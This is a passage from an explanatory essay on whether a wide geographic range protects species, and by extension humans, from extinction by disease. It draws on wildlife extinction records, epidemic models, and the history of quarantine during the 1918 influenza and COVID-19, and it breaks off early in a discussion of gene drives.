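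If Lockwood is right, the species had a continental range but very few locations in IUCN's sense, because damage to one small area could affect every future generation. The great auk, a flightless seabird, had a similar weakness. *Demographic reconstruction from ancient DNA supports rapid extinction of the great auk* describes a bird that may once have numbered in the millions and lived all around the North Atlantic. But it had to breed on land, and people could easily reach and plunder its colonies on a limited number of islands.

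### What carries over to humans

Humans can have children almost anywhere, so they don't share the locust's dependence on particular breeding grounds. The dependence on distant suppliers that Baum warns about is a partial parallel, but losing those suppliers would mainly threaten collapse rather than extinction, because farmers and hunter-gatherers lived on every continent except Antarctica long before there was a global economy.

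The pigeon's weakness is closer to a human one. People also depend on groups for food, protection and partners, so survivors scattered one to a town would be much worse off than the same number living together on a few islands.

The human range depends more on culture than other animals' ranges do. A clam that lives in many climates probably has a body, or a set of related species, that can tolerate them. Humans live in the Arctic because they know how to make warm clothes and find food there. That knowledge is part of the adaptability Longrich stresses, but survivors can lose it. Humans as a species know how to live almost anywhere, but a particular group of survivors might know how to live in only one place.

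Technology also has no close parallel in the fossil record. It could let people store food, predict a disaster or sometimes prevent one, but it also creates new dangers and connects populations that used to be separate. Fossil animals had no such technology, so we can't determine from their range data which effect is larger.

The fossil record is, however, a fair test of the narrow claim that a species will survive at all. Palaeontologists count a genus as a survivor even if nearly all its members died and it took a million years to recover. Their finding that widespread genera usually survive therefore relies on the same low standard of success as the dispersal argument.

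Numbers from these studies should not be applied directly to people. For example, the 20% loss among the most widespread bivalves does not estimate the chance that humans would die out after a similar impact. Foster and colleagues tested how well one mass extinction predicts another by training a program on one and testing it on the other two. In four of the six combinations, given one genus that died out and one that survived, the program would have correctly identified which had died out only 53 to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those genera were all marine animals facing natural disasters, and humans facing an engineered or agentic threat would differ much more from the cases used to train the program.

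## Can disease alone end a species?

A pathogen that lives in only one species loses what it lives on when an outbreak kills its hosts. Hunters of passenger pigeons, by contrast, had other things to eat and could keep shooting after the birds became scarce. Because of this dependence on the host, some modellers have dismissed the idea that disease could wipe out a whole species of bird or mammal. The wildlife record partly supports them, but it also includes cases where the pathogen persisted after the host disappeared.

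### Disease in the extinction record

Smith, Sax and Lafferty (2006), in *Evidence for the role of infectious disease in species extinction and endangerment*, searched the IUCN Red List for extinctions that involved disease. The list cited disease as a contributing factor in 31 of 833 plant and animal extinctions since 1500 (3.7%), but never as the only cause. Most of the 31 species lived on islands. The list also cited disease as a threat to 223 of 2,852 critically endangered species, but Smith and colleagues found no conclusive evidence for this in the overwhelming majority of cases, as MacPhee and Greenwood (2013) note in *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction*.

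In *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024) think such figures are too low. Biologists often lacked the means to detect a pathogen, or had never studied the species closely enough to notice that it was ill. Most extinctions have several causes, and disease is harder to see than a cause such as deforestation. Once a species is extinct, nobody can test whether a suspected pathogen would have killed it. A long-established disease is especially easy to miss because it may weaken a population without an obvious outbreak.

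These are good reasons to expect missed cases, but the Red List can also overstate the role of disease. *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species* checked the research behind its listing of 421 amphibian species as threatened by chytridiomycosis, a fungal skin disease. Only 15% of those species had both a confirmed infection and confirmed illness. The 3.7% figure therefore counts suspected cases, and the true share could be well above it.

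In the best-proven case of extinction by disease, the last known members of *Partula turgida*, a Polynesian land snail, died of a parasitic infection in a captive colony at London Zoo. An introduced predatory snail had already wiped out the species in the wild, and MacPhee and Greenwood point out that so few animals could easily have died of something else.

### Why the pathogen usually disappears first

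In the simplest models, a pathogen that infects only one species always dies out before its host, as de Castro and Bolker (2005) explain in *Mechanisms of disease-induced extinction*. This result depends on how contact between hosts changes as their numbers fall.

Suppose that N hosts live in a fixed area, of which S are uninfected and I are infected. Each host makes C(N) contacts a day, and p is the chance that a contact between an infected and an uninfected host passes on the disease. *Species decline and extinction* (2010), a mathematical study, gives the number of new infections per day as

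p × C(N) × S × (I/N)

The last term, I/N, is the chance that a contact is with an infected host. If hosts meet at random, halving their number in the same area halves the contacts each one makes. Biologists call this density-dependent transmission. In frequency-dependent transmission, each host makes the same number of contacts no matter how few hosts are left, as animals might if they sought out the same number of mates.

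The reproduction number is the average number of others that one infected host infects. Suppose it is 4 when a disease first reaches a population of a million. If the population were smaller, and still almost entirely uninfected, the number would be:

| Hosts in the area | Density-dependent | Frequency-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 4 |
| 250,000 | 1 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 4 |

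With density-dependent transmission, an outbreak starts to shrink once only 250,000 of the original million hosts remain uninfected, because each case then leads to less than one new case on average. Deaths continue because many hosts are already infected and will infect a few more. If every infected host dies and none are born in the meantime, the standard equations leave about 20,000 hosts alive when the pathogen disappears, so the species survives a 98% loss. Under frequency-dependent transmission, with everything else the same, the equations leave no survivors.

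Immunity greatly changes that second result. Hosts that recover and become immune remain in the population, so some contacts that might have spread the disease no longer do. Under either kind of transmission, an outbreak can then end with many hosts alive.

Which version applies depends partly on how the survivors behave. According to *Species decline and extinction*, the frequency-dependent version suits hosts that gather in part of their habitat as others die, keeping their density there the same, while the density-dependent version suits hosts that stay where they were and become sparser.

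### How the host can die out first

De Castro and Bolker reviewed the conditions under which disease can cause extinction. These conditions include a small starting population, a reservoir for the disease, and transmission that doesn't fall with population density. Field studies most often cite the first two.

A small population can disappear by chance even when the disease is about to burn out. If 2% of hosts escape infection, a population of a million has 20,000 survivors, but a population of 500 has ten, which might all be male and so unable to reproduce.

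MacPhee and Greenwood expect an extremely lethal disease to run out of victims, leaving a few scattered or immune survivors. They think a single outbreak could end a species only under the most extreme conditions. If the disease has a reservoir in another species or the environment, however, scarcity no longer protects the last hosts, because the reservoir keeps infecting them and the disease can return year after year.

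Balstad and Baskett (2026), in *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue*, simulated a new disease 2,500 times for each set of assumptions. Extinction was generally more likely with a reservoir. Without one, the disease often died out after reducing the number of hosts, and the population recovered. Extinction was less likely in large populations, and least likely when hosts could recover and become immune.

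An Allee effect, like the one that may have doomed the passenger pigeon, can make even density-dependent transmission fatal to a species. In the model in *Species decline and extinction*, a healthy population settles at an upper level, K, but dies out if it falls below a lower level, W. The outcome depends on the number of uninfected hosts at which the reproduction number is 1, which was 250,000 in the example above. Host and pathogen can coexist if this threshold is close to K, but if it is near or below W, the disease drives the population under W and both eventually die out. In the example, the outbreak would leave only 20,000 members, so a species that needed at least 100,000 would be lost.

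### Rats and birds on islands

Two species of rat lived only on Christmas Island, which covers 135 square kilometres in the Indian Ocean. They were abundant when collectors first arrived in 1887. A ship probably brought black rats in 1899, and people soon saw sick native rats crawling along footpaths. Nobody saw either native species after 1905. The parasitologist H.E. Durham suspected a trypanosome, a single-celled blood parasite, carried by the black rats' fleas.

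A century later, Wyatt, Campos and colleagues (2008), in *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island (Indian Ocean)*, tested 21 museum specimens for the parasite's DNA. They found it in six, including black rats and members of one native species, the Christmas Island rat. They found none in three native rats collected before the black rats arrived.

This before-and-after comparison is weaker than it seems, because all three earlier specimens were bulldog rats, the other native species. No early specimens of the Christmas Island rat were available, and three animals are too few to show that the parasite was absent. The black rats might also have killed the native rats or taken their food. Wyatt and colleagues reply that black rats live alongside another rat species on eight of the Marshall Islands, and that Christmas Island's native shrew outlasted both native rats by many decades. The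 shrew is now extinct too, and Discover Wildlife reports that the parasite may have killed many shrews, although Wyatt and colleagues thought they were unlikely to be susceptible.

If disease wiped out the native rats, black rats probably made that possible by acting as a reservoir. Most black rats survive the infection, so they could have kept passing it to the native rats until no native rats were left. The native rats' large numbers would not have protected them, because they all lived on the same small island as the black rats.

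In Hawaii, at least 12 species of land bird disappeared around the beginning of the 20th century, when researchers first detected avian malaria there. A mosquito introduced decades earlier spreads both malaria and avian pox. Because mosquitoes carry the infection between birds, transmission may not fall much as the birds become scarce. However, nobody observed the epidemics thought to have killed off these species, and researchers can't test extinct birds for susceptibility.

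The strongest evidence is that several bird species now survive only high in the mountains, because the malaria parasite can't complete its development in mosquitoes below about 13°C. The harm therefore varies by place, as the dispersal argument requires. But the safe zone is only a narrow band of forest. McCallum and colleagues cite a projection that 2°C of warming would move the 13°C line above the present forest on the island of Hawaii, and trees would spread uphill much more slowly than mosquitoes.

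### Bats and antelopes across a continent

White-nose syndrome is a fungal disease that attacks bats while they hibernate. Since scientists first detected it in North America in 2006, it has eliminated several bat species from particular areas or whole regions. The fungus can survive in a cave without any bats, so even a small number of bats that later hibernate there can catch it. Whether a population survives depends on the species and on the temperature and humidity of its cave. European bats appear to have lived with the fungus for thousands of years.

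Saiga antelopes in central Asia have suffered even more sudden losses. A bacterium that they usually carry without harm can kill them in hot, humid conditions, and one die-off killed up to 60% of the species. Neither the saiga nor any of the bat species that McCallum and colleagues discuss has died out everywhere.

White-nose syndrome comes closest to causing the continent-wide loss that would count against Longrich's argument. It shows that a reservoir can make a disease far more dangerous to a widespread species, but it has not yet driven one extinct.

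### The Tasmanian devil's tumour

Tasmanian devils pass on a facial cancer when they bite each other, and the cancer cells themselves are the infectious agent. Researchers first described the disease in 1996, and it has since reduced some local populations by up to 90%.

The disease is the best test of frequency-dependent transmission because it has no known reservoir. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, a 2006 paper on the tumour, explains that devils bite each other especially when mating. They would still look for mates in a sparse population, so the tumour might spread like a sexually transmitted disease, with no population density below which it must die out.

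Later evidence is mixed. *Disruption of Metapopulation Structure Reduces Tasmanian Devil Facial Tumour Disease Spread* cites evidence for frequency-dependent transmission and a more recent study supporting density dependence. It suggests that both may operate, with a minimum density below which the disease can't cause an epidemic. In *Frequency‐dependent transmission of Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans in eastern newts*, Tompros, Dean and colleagues (2021) put infected and healthy newts together in water tanks and found that frequency-dependent transmission best explained how a salamander fungus spread.

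The devils have not died out, and some now have genetic changes associated with resistance. According to the 2006 paper, no pathogen limited to one host species was known to have driven that species entirely to extinction, and the devils still don't provide an example. *Species decline and extinction* likewise says that evidence of frequency-dependent transmission eliminating a population is elusive. The equations allow this kind of extinction, but real cases provide much better support for extinction involving reservoirs.

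### Chytrid fungus and the disputed count

The fungus that causes most chytridiomycosis came from the Korean peninsula, and the amphibian trade spread it around the world during the last century. It has almost every advantage that the theory describes. Its spores swim through water, so it can spread between frogs that never meet. Tadpoles can carry it in their mouthparts, and tolerant frog species keep it in streams where more vulnerable species are dying. A frog species can therefore be down to its last few members and still face as much infection as before.

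In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues linked the disease to declines in 501 amphibian species, including 90 presumed extinctions. Those 90 are nearly three times the 31 extinctions, across all species, that Smith and colleagues had linked to disease.

Lambert, Womack and colleagues (2020) could not reproduce the evidence ratings behind the 501. When they applied the stated rules to the published data, more than half of the ratings changed, many of them to expert opinion only. By the original ratings, almost 12% of the species were listed on expert opinion alone, and fewer than 5% had good sampling from before and after their decline. Lambert and colleagues also noted that the cited sources often attributed the declines to other threats, such as habitat loss.

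In *Response to Comment on “Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity”*, Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2020) said that the critics had treated four columns of a data table as if they were all the evidence. The ratings also drew on 454 references and on specialists who knew the species. Older sources could name the wrong cause because nobody had described the fungal disease chytridiomycosis until 1998. For example, a 1989 study noted that Australia's corroboree frogs had declined during a drought, but later research showed that the disease had played a part.

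Lambert and colleagues make the better case about transparency, since outsiders should be able to check how a species got its rating. But they agree that the fungus has done great harm, and a rating that nobody can reproduce may still be correct. The exact total also matters less for deciding whether disease can end a species than for planning conservation. If only one in ten of the 90 presumed extinctions were real and due mainly to the fungus, the disease would still have ended nine species.

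Some species presumed extinct may still survive. Researchers have rediscovered harlequin frogs after drastic declines, and some other frog populations have grown again while the fungus remained. Balstad and Baskett call this evolutionary rescue, in which individuals with a helpful gene survive more often and their descendants rebuild the population. They cite similar adaptation in bats and Tasmanian devils. Rescue isn't guaranteed, and disease has wiped out local populations of bighorn sheep and black-footed ferrets.

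### Do humans meet the conditions?

There are 8 billion humans, so chance deaths could not affect the species' survival until a disease had killed almost everyone. Many people also recover from infections with lasting immunity, which was the hosts' best protection in Balstad and Baskett's simulations.

Humans could meet the reservoir condition, because some human diseases persist in animals, though others, such as smallpox, lived only in people. But a reservoir species endangers only the people who come into contact with it. The black rats lived all over Christmas Island, and tolerant frogs share streams with vulnerable ones. Few wild animals live everywhere humans do, so a wide range should give people more protection from a reservoir than the island's native rats had. People can also act against a reservoir. Europe eliminated rabies from its foxes by vaccinating them, although McCallum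 and colleagues know of no other vaccine that has eliminated a disease from a wild population.

Human transmission doesn't fit either simple model. *A systemic approach to assess the potential and risks of wildlife culling* gives sexually transmitted diseases in humans as an example of frequency dependence. Other human contacts might also persist as numbers fell, because people live in households and need each other's help. Survivors of an epidemic might leave half-empty villages and gather in towns, as hosts do in the frequency-dependent model. But people in separate communities may have no contact with each other, and the models above leave this out by treating hosts as one mixed population.

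Deliberate changes in behaviour matter more than the choice between the models. In both, hosts carry on as usual while others die around them. People can decide to meet less often, and if they keep only a fraction f of their usual contacts, a reproduction number of 4 becomes

4 × f

Cutting contacts by more than three-quarters brings the reproduction number below 1, so the outbreak shrinks even if transmission is entirely frequency-dependent. The COVID-19 measures in Wuhan that Thorstad cites suggest how large this effect can be. The calculation assumes that everyone reduces contact equally. In practice, some people have to keep working to supply food and care for the sick, and others may flee and take the disease with them. Reducing contact between people also does not prevent infections from a reservoir.

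Evolution would probably help humans less than it has helped frogs. In Balstad and Baskett's model, extinction was more likely when a disease went through more generations per host generation, and a human generation lasts decades. People would have to rely on medicine and on the resistance that Adalja expects some of them to have already. The pathogen in the model doesn't evolve, so the model can't show whether a disease would become milder or overcome the hosts' new defences.

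## Would a pandemic reach every community?

Even in a fully mixed population, an outbreak can end before everyone has caught the disease, as in the earlier example that left about 20,000 hosts out of a million. Hébert-Dufresne, Althouse and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond R0*, give the equation that Kermack and McKendrick worked out almost a century ago for the share of a population, z, that catches a disease before the outbreak ends:

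z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

R₀ is the reproduction number at the start, when nobody is immune. The term e^(−R₀z) is the chance that a given person avoids catching the disease from any of those who have it, which is why z appears on both sides. Solving the equation for a few values gives:

| R₀ | Infected | Never infected | Never infected, out of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 42% | 3.4 billion |
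| 2 | 80% | 20% | 1.7 billion |
| 3 | 94% | 6% | 490 million |
| 4 | 98% | 2% | 160 million |

With an R₀ of 4, about 160 million people would remain even if the disease killed everyone it infected. That is about 200 people in a town of 10,000. But the equation covers only a single outbreak, and a disease with a reservoir could return.

### Why real outbreaks infect fewer people

The equation assumes that infection leads to death or complete immunity, that everyone is equally susceptible and that nobody enters or leaves the population. It also assumes that people mix at random and that the population is large enough for chance not to matter. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues point out that these conditions rarely hold. When they compared the equation with six real outbreaks, it consistently predicted too many infections.

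With an estimated R₀ of 1.77, the equation implies that 72% of people in Baltimore would catch influenza in 1918, but only about 40% did. For smallpox in Europe between 1958 and 1973, it implies 95%, but the reported figure was 55%. These comparisons are rough because the estimates of R₀ and of the share infected didn't always come from the same population.

Someone with a contagious disease mostly sees the same family, friends and colleagues, who also see each other, so the disease soon runs out of new people to infect in that circle. People also differ in how many others they infect. Ebola in West Africa in 2014 had an R₀ similar to that of the 1918 influenza, but most people with Ebola infected nobody, while a few infected more than ten others. Outbreaks that spread this unevenly are more likely to die out by chance. Ebola infected only about a thousandth as many people as the 1918 influenza,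 although better health care and changes in behaviour also help explain the difference.

Differences in susceptibility have a similar effect. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (2026) proves that, for a given average susceptibility, an epidemic is largest when everyone is equally susceptible. If people differ, the most susceptible tend to catch the disease early, and those who remain are harder to infect.

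All of this suggests that the 2% figure is too low for most real diseases with an R₀ of 4. The people who escape could be a few in every town or the whole population of some remote places, depending on how the disease travels.

### Travel links and map distance

During the Black Death, disease moved across Europe roughly as a wave, reaching nearby places before distant ones. Air travel has broken that pattern. Brockmann and Helbing (2013), in *The Hidden Geometry of Complex, Network-Driven Contagion Phenomena*, modelled the spread of disease among 4,069 airports joined by 25,453 direct routes. They replaced map distance with what they call effective distance. For a direct route, this is

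d = 1 − ln P

where P is the share of travellers leaving one place who go straight to the other. If half of them do, the distance is 1.7. If one in a thousand does, it is 7.9. For a journey with several legs, the distances add up, and the effective distance between two places is the length of the shortest route.

In a simulated pandemic that began in Hong Kong, map distance explained 34% of the variation in when the disease reached each airport, and effective distance explained 97%. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, map distance from Mexico explained only about 4% of the variation in when 140 countries confirmed their first case, while arrival dates got later roughly in line with effective distance.

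Effective distance can differ by direction. Nearly everyone who leaves a small island may fly to the same large city, but hardly any of the city's travellers fly to the island. The effective distance from the city to the island is therefore much greater than the distance back, which gives the island some protection from diseases that begin elsewhere.

That protection is mostly a delay, since the simulated disease eventually reached every airport. Effective distance depends on the logarithm of a place's share of travellers, so cutting that share to a hundredth adds only 4.6 to the distance. The model doesn't cover a complete halt to travel, because its passengers keep flying as usual throughout the pandemic. It also leaves out villages and islands without an airport, where the people most likely to escape a pandemic live.

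### A threshold for long-range mixing

More long-distance travel might also change which pathogens survive. Rauch and Bar-Yam (2006), in *Long-range interactions and evolutionary stability in a predator-prey system*, simulated hosts and pathogens on a square grid. Each site is empty or holds one host, either healthy or infected. At every step, healthy hosts can reproduce into empty neighbouring sites, pathogens can infect neighbouring hosts, and infected hosts can die. The pathogens also mutate, so some strains spread faster than others.

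When all contact is local, the fastest-spreading strains of a pathogen die out because they kill every host within reach. Slower strains survive elsewhere, and the host populations recover. Hosts and pathogens can coexist this way for at least 100,000 generations, even though local populations constantly disappear.

Rauch and Bar-Yam then replaced some of the local links with links to random sites across the grid, so a fast strain could reach new hosts before it ran out of nearby ones. Coexistence remained stable until the share of long-range links passed a critical level, then failed abruptly. Above that level, the fast strains took over everywhere, used up their hosts and died out. The hosts suffered severe losses but only sometimes went extinct.

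The critical share of long-range links varied widely. With one setting for how quickly infected hosts died, it was 0.001 when hosts reproduced slowly and 0.45 when they reproduced four times as fast. In a version where only the pathogens travelled long distances, the fast-reproducing hosts and their pathogens coexisted however much mixing there was.

In *Transition to extinction*, Bar-Yam (2016) described the result in stronger terms, writing that the entire host population dies beyond the critical point and that human civilization may be approaching such a threshold. The 2006 paper is the better guide to what the model showed, and it does not support the claim that the hosts always die out.

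The model differs greatly from human society, since its infected hosts never recover or become immune and its healthy hosts never avoid the sick. Bar-Yam concedes that the analysis leaves out how people respond to epidemics. In 2014, for example, many airlines cut or stopped flights to West Africa, which may be one reason so few Ebola cases appeared elsewhere. Bar-Yam also concedes that nobody knows how close the world is to a threshold. Slow reproduction makes hosts more vulnerable in the model, and humans reproduce very slowly compared with the speed of an epidemic, but nobody has converted the model's settings into human terms.

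If the change is abrupt, having lived safely with a certain amount of travel doesn't show that more travel would be safe. This strengthens Manheim's objection to using past pandemics as a guide, but it gives no reason to think that a real threshold is near.

### Places that kept out the 1918 influenza

The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed at least 50 million people and reached nearly every inhabited part of the world. Many countries tried to stop it at their ports. According to *Back to the Future*, a review of the pandemic's lessons, most failed because they acted too late or because infected travellers got through.

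McLeod, Baker and colleagues (2008), in *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*, identified four places that did better. American Samoa, mainland Australia, Tasmania and New Caledonia all had strict quarantines, in which everyone on an arriving ship had to wait, or in New Caledonia's case everyone leaving Australia for the territory. The results were very different from those in places that had weaker controls or none:

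| Place | Strict quarantine? | Influenza arrived | Deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Yes | 1920 | 0 |
| Tasmania | Yes | August 1919 | 0.81 |
| Mainland Australia | Yes | January 1919 | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Yes | July 1921 | Under 10 |
| New Zealand | No | 1918 | 7.4 |
| Fiji | No | 1918 | 52 |
| Tahiti | No | 1918 | 190 |
| Western Samoa | No | 1918 | 190 to 220 |

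Western Samoa had the highest death rate of any country or territory in the pandemic, and food shortages and a lack of medical help made it worse. American Samoa, with about 8,000 people, recorded no deaths from influenza, even when the disease finally arrived. The two are neighbours, so remoteness can't explain the difference.

*Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories*, a study of the 2009 pandemic, reports that all four had infections after their quarantines ended. Fiji's remote Lau and Yasawa islands were the only part of the South Pacific with no reported arrival of pandemic influenza between 1918 and 1922.

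Delay still seems to have saved many lives. Tasmania's chief health officer thought the disease was milder by the time it arrived there. McLeod and colleagues say the virus may have weakened, but found little good evidence for this or any other explanation. Differences in poverty, crowding and earlier immunity may also have contributed.

### Remote communities in Alaska and Colorado

Remoteness could make the 1918 influenza deadlier once it arrived. Khakurel, Sattenspiel and Mamelund (2025) report in *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA* that some Alaskan communities lost more than 90% of their people. That is far above the death rate in any large city, and close to the complete loss of a community, which the argument that geographic spread protects against extinction has to allow for.

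Yet eight other Alaskan communities had no recorded influenza deaths in the first wave. They turned travellers away or quarantined them, and posted armed guards on the trails. Fairbanks, with about 3,500 people, kept its restrictions for 80 days. Several Alaska Native villages also protected themselves with voluntary quarantines. Rough country and a lack of snow had already reduced travel that autumn, which probably made the restrictions easier to enforce.

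Protection depended heavily on keeping quarantine in place. Cape Nome ended its quarantine within days because no passengers from the season's last steamship seemed ill, and then lost 334 people, 8.5% of its population. Khakurel and colleagues found little evidence of similar measures in the later waves, so their study doesn't show that the eight communities escaped every wave.

*Nonpharmaceutical Influenza Mitigation Strategies, US Communities, 1918–1920 Pandemic* (Markel, Stern and colleagues, 2006) describes six communities elsewhere in the United States that had few or no cases and at most one death in the deadliest wave. The best known is Gunnison, a Colorado mining town that isolated itself and avoided the disease for about four months. Isolation was easier because its ranching families could largely feed themselves.

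Markel and colleagues say they can't prove that the measures saved any of the six communities. They chose communities that had already escaped, so their sample would exclude places that took the same precautions and failed. Fletcher, a Vermont village of 737 people, may have just been remote and lucky. The evidence for quarantine is stronger in the South Pacific, where McLeod and colleagues could compare places with and without it.

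### COVID-19 and the last places it reached

By 2009, airlines flew to every Pacific country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands, so COVID-19 had many more ways to spread than influenza had in 1918. By April 2020 it had reached the Yanomami, an Indigenous people of the Amazon, and that December it reached a Chilean base in Antarctica.

A few small island nations and territories avoided outbreaks for much longer. Tuvalu had no community spread until November 2022, and Tokelau reported its first cases that December, nearly three years after the pandemic began. By then, most adults in both places had received a vaccine. Nobody can confirm whether the virus reached the world's most isolated peoples, because nobody tests them.

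COVID-19 is a poor test of whether isolation can last, because many governments stopped trying to keep it out. Several Pacific countries reopened their borders in 2022, when most of their people had been vaccinated and closure was doing more harm than the disease seemed likely to do. They might have kept their borders closed if the disease had killed half of those it infected.

### Bird flu in the far south

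Wild animals can't impose a quarantine, so their diseases show how much protection distance gives without one. A strain of H5N1 bird flu that has spread around the world since 2021 reached South Georgia, a remote island in the South Atlantic, in 2023. Bamford, Fenney and colleagues (2025), in *Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza Viruses (HPAIV)*, used drones to count southern elephant seals on the island's three largest breeding beaches and found, on average, 47% fewer breeding females in 2024 than in 2022.

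If the same was true of the whole island, about 53,000 females were missing. Some may have bred elsewhere or skipped a year, although Bamford and colleagues think many had died. The losses also varied from place to place, and smaller or more isolated beaches may have suffered less, so the island-wide figure could be too high.

In October and November 2024, the virus appeared on Crozet and Kerguelen, two island groups in the southern Indian Ocean. *Circumpolar spread of avian influenza H5N1 to southern Indian Ocean islands* (Clessin, Briand and colleagues, 2025) presents genetic evidence suggesting that it reached each group separately from South Georgia, roughly 6,000 kilometres away, and not from South Africa, which is much closer. As with diseases spread by air travel, the movements of infected animals seem to have mattered more than distance.

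The virus probably spread from Crozet to Heard Island, 1,800 kilometres away, in about August 2025. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Scientists determine extent of H5 avian influenza bird flu outbreak* estimates that around 13,000 of the island's 17,000 elephant seal pups died. Surveys found no unusual deaths in the two bird species that live only there, although the scientists made only two short visits.

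Australia was the last continent without the strain until June 2026, when a migratory seabird tested positive (Vaid, 2026, *First case of H5 bird flu confirmed in Australia*). In October the strain reached Macquarie Island, between Australia and Antarctica (The Straits Times, 2026, *Australia confirms first H5N1 bird flu case on sub-Antarctic Macquarie Island*).

Distance therefore delayed the virus for years but did not keep it out. *Skuas as sentinels of high pathogenicity avian influenza H5N1* reports smaller losses in Antarctica than on the islands to its north. *Avian cholera causes mass mortality at penguin mega-colonies amid H5N1 HPAI outbreaks* attributes a large die-off of Antarctic penguins to a bacterial disease rather than the virus. The outbreak has not driven any species extinct, but several island seabirds breed in only a few places and were already in decline.

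### When a delay becomes an escape

For the species to survive, a community only has to avoid a disease until the disease has disappeared everywhere else or someone has a vaccine. The 1918 influenza never disappeared. Most people who caught it recovered, and the virus was still circulating when it reached New Caledonia in 1921.

A disease that killed nearly everyone it infected would run short of hosts if it had no reservoir, as the density models predict, and a community that stayed isolated for a few years might then be safe for good. If the disease did have a reservoir, the community would have to stay isolated for as long as the reservoir remained infected.

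The number of isolated communities that escape a pandemic depends heavily on how long they must stay isolated. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 communities each have a 20% chance per year of letting the disease in, independently of one another. About 64 would still be uninfected after two years, 11 after ten years and one after twenty. Real communities could be infected together, for instance if they all depended on the same supply ship. But even quite imperfect isolation can protect many communities from a short pandemic.

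Fear of a disease that killed most of its victims should make isolation stricter, because people would have a much stronger reason to keep strangers out than they did in 1918. That year, Cape Nome opened up because nobody looked ill, and the town of Douglas in Alaska recorded its first deaths after it lifted its restrictions. RAND's researchers expected people to keep strangers out in their pandemic scenario. The evidence from 1918 gives this some support, since small towns managed to isolate themselves with guards and roadblocks against a far less deadly disease.

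But fear helps only communities that hear of the danger before the disease arrives. Gunnison and the Yerba Buena naval base in San Francisco Bay had weeks of warning as influenza moved west, while towns on the East Coast had little time to prepare. The death rates above 90% in parts of Alaska show what can happen to a small community without that time or outside help.

### What large, connected populations add

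A large, connected population gives a pathogen more people to infect and faster routes between them. It also has more laboratories, doctors and vaccine factories, and a better chance of noticing a new disease early. Modern societies developed COVID-19 vaccines and shipped them to places as remote as Tokelau, which scattered bands of early humans could not have done.

Some connections are far more likely to spread disease than others. Warnings can travel without anyone carrying the disease. In 1918, news of influenza reached Alaska in September, and the first wave began there in October. McLeod and colleagues suggest that islands could continue to trade during a pandemic if crews stayed on board and cargo handlers took precautions. A community that can stop visitors but still receive news and medicine has a better chance than one with no outside contact.

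Uncontacted peoples are unlikely to catch a disease early, but they would get no warning of it and no vaccine, and the loggers and miners who enter their land might keep coming. Towns like Gunnison are much easier to reach but may be better protected, because they can learn of the danger and close themselves off.

Vaccines and early detection would probably do most to reduce deaths in the connected world. They are less important to whether anyone survives at all, because even a disease that medicine could not stop would still have to reach the places that had closed themselves off. In 1918 only a few such places kept influenza out, most of them only for months, but they did so with quarantine stations and guards, before anyone had identified the virus.

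## What engineering an organism could change

Natural diseases face several limits that help their hosts survive. A pathogen that kills its hosts runs short of them, and some individuals resist it. It also has to get from one host to the next, which is why guards on a trail could keep influenza out of an Alaskan town. A designer might weaken some of these limits by making an organism that evolution would never produce. Others would remain, because an engineered organism still needs food and a place to live, and natural selection acts on its descendants.

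### Myxoma virus in Australian rabbits

Settlers brought wild European rabbits to Australia in the mid-1800s, and the rabbits soon ruined crops and stripped the land of plants. In 1950 Australia released myxoma virus to control them. The virus came from South America, where it causes a mostly harmless skin growth in a local species of rabbit. It killed an estimated 99.8% of the European rabbits it infected.

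Mosquitoes carried myxoma virus across the rabbits' entire Australian range within five years, according to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*. Rabbit numbers fell by more than 90% (*Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*), but the species survived. For comparison, a disease that infected every human and killed 99.8% of them would leave about 16 million people.

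Slightly milder strains of myxoma virus took over within two years, even though people kept releasing the deadlier virus. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* explains that these moderately weakened strains spread best because rabbits infected with them could pass on the virus for longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mosquitoes carry the virus from a sick rabbit to one new rabbit every two days. A strain that kills in 10 days infects five others, and one that kills in 20 days infects ten. A very mild strain infects only three if the rabbit's immune system clears it after six days.

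Selection favoured the strains that spread best, and these still killed most of the rabbits they infected. The first milder strains killed 90 to 99%, and those that dominated later killed 60 to 95%. The rabbits also evolved resistance, which researchers could detect two years after the release. Much the same happened in Europe after someone released a different strain in France.

The virus did not keep getting milder. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* describes strains from the 1990s that caused a fatal collapse of the immune system in laboratory rabbits. Some killed faster than the original virus. The paper interprets this as the virus adapting to rabbits that had become harder to infect or kill. The early decline in severity therefore does not show that a new disease will become harmless with time.

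The case still supports the dispersal argument. As Longrich's view would predict, an abundant mammal spread across a continent survived an extremely lethal disease that people had released on purpose. But those people used a natural virus and wanted to reduce the rabbit population, not eliminate it. Rabbits also breed quickly enough to evolve resistance within a few years. Humans breed too slowly for that, so they would have to rely on existing resistance, and on medicine and isolation, which rabbits lack.

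### Gene drives and the problem of empty space

Biologists have also considered controlling pests with gene drives. A parent normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive is a genetic change that more than half of the offspring inherit, so it can spread through a population even if it harms the organisms that carry it. A suppression drive is meant to shrink the population, for instance by leaving too few fertile females.

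In a well-mixed population, where any two individuals might mate, a perfectly efficient drive of this kind would eventually eliminate everyone if no resistance evolved and the drive didn't disappear by chance at the start. *Slow and steady wins the race* simulated two such drives in populations spread over space. The drives failed in 10,132 of 20,000 simulations (50.7%), even though they were perfectly efficient and resistance could not evolve.

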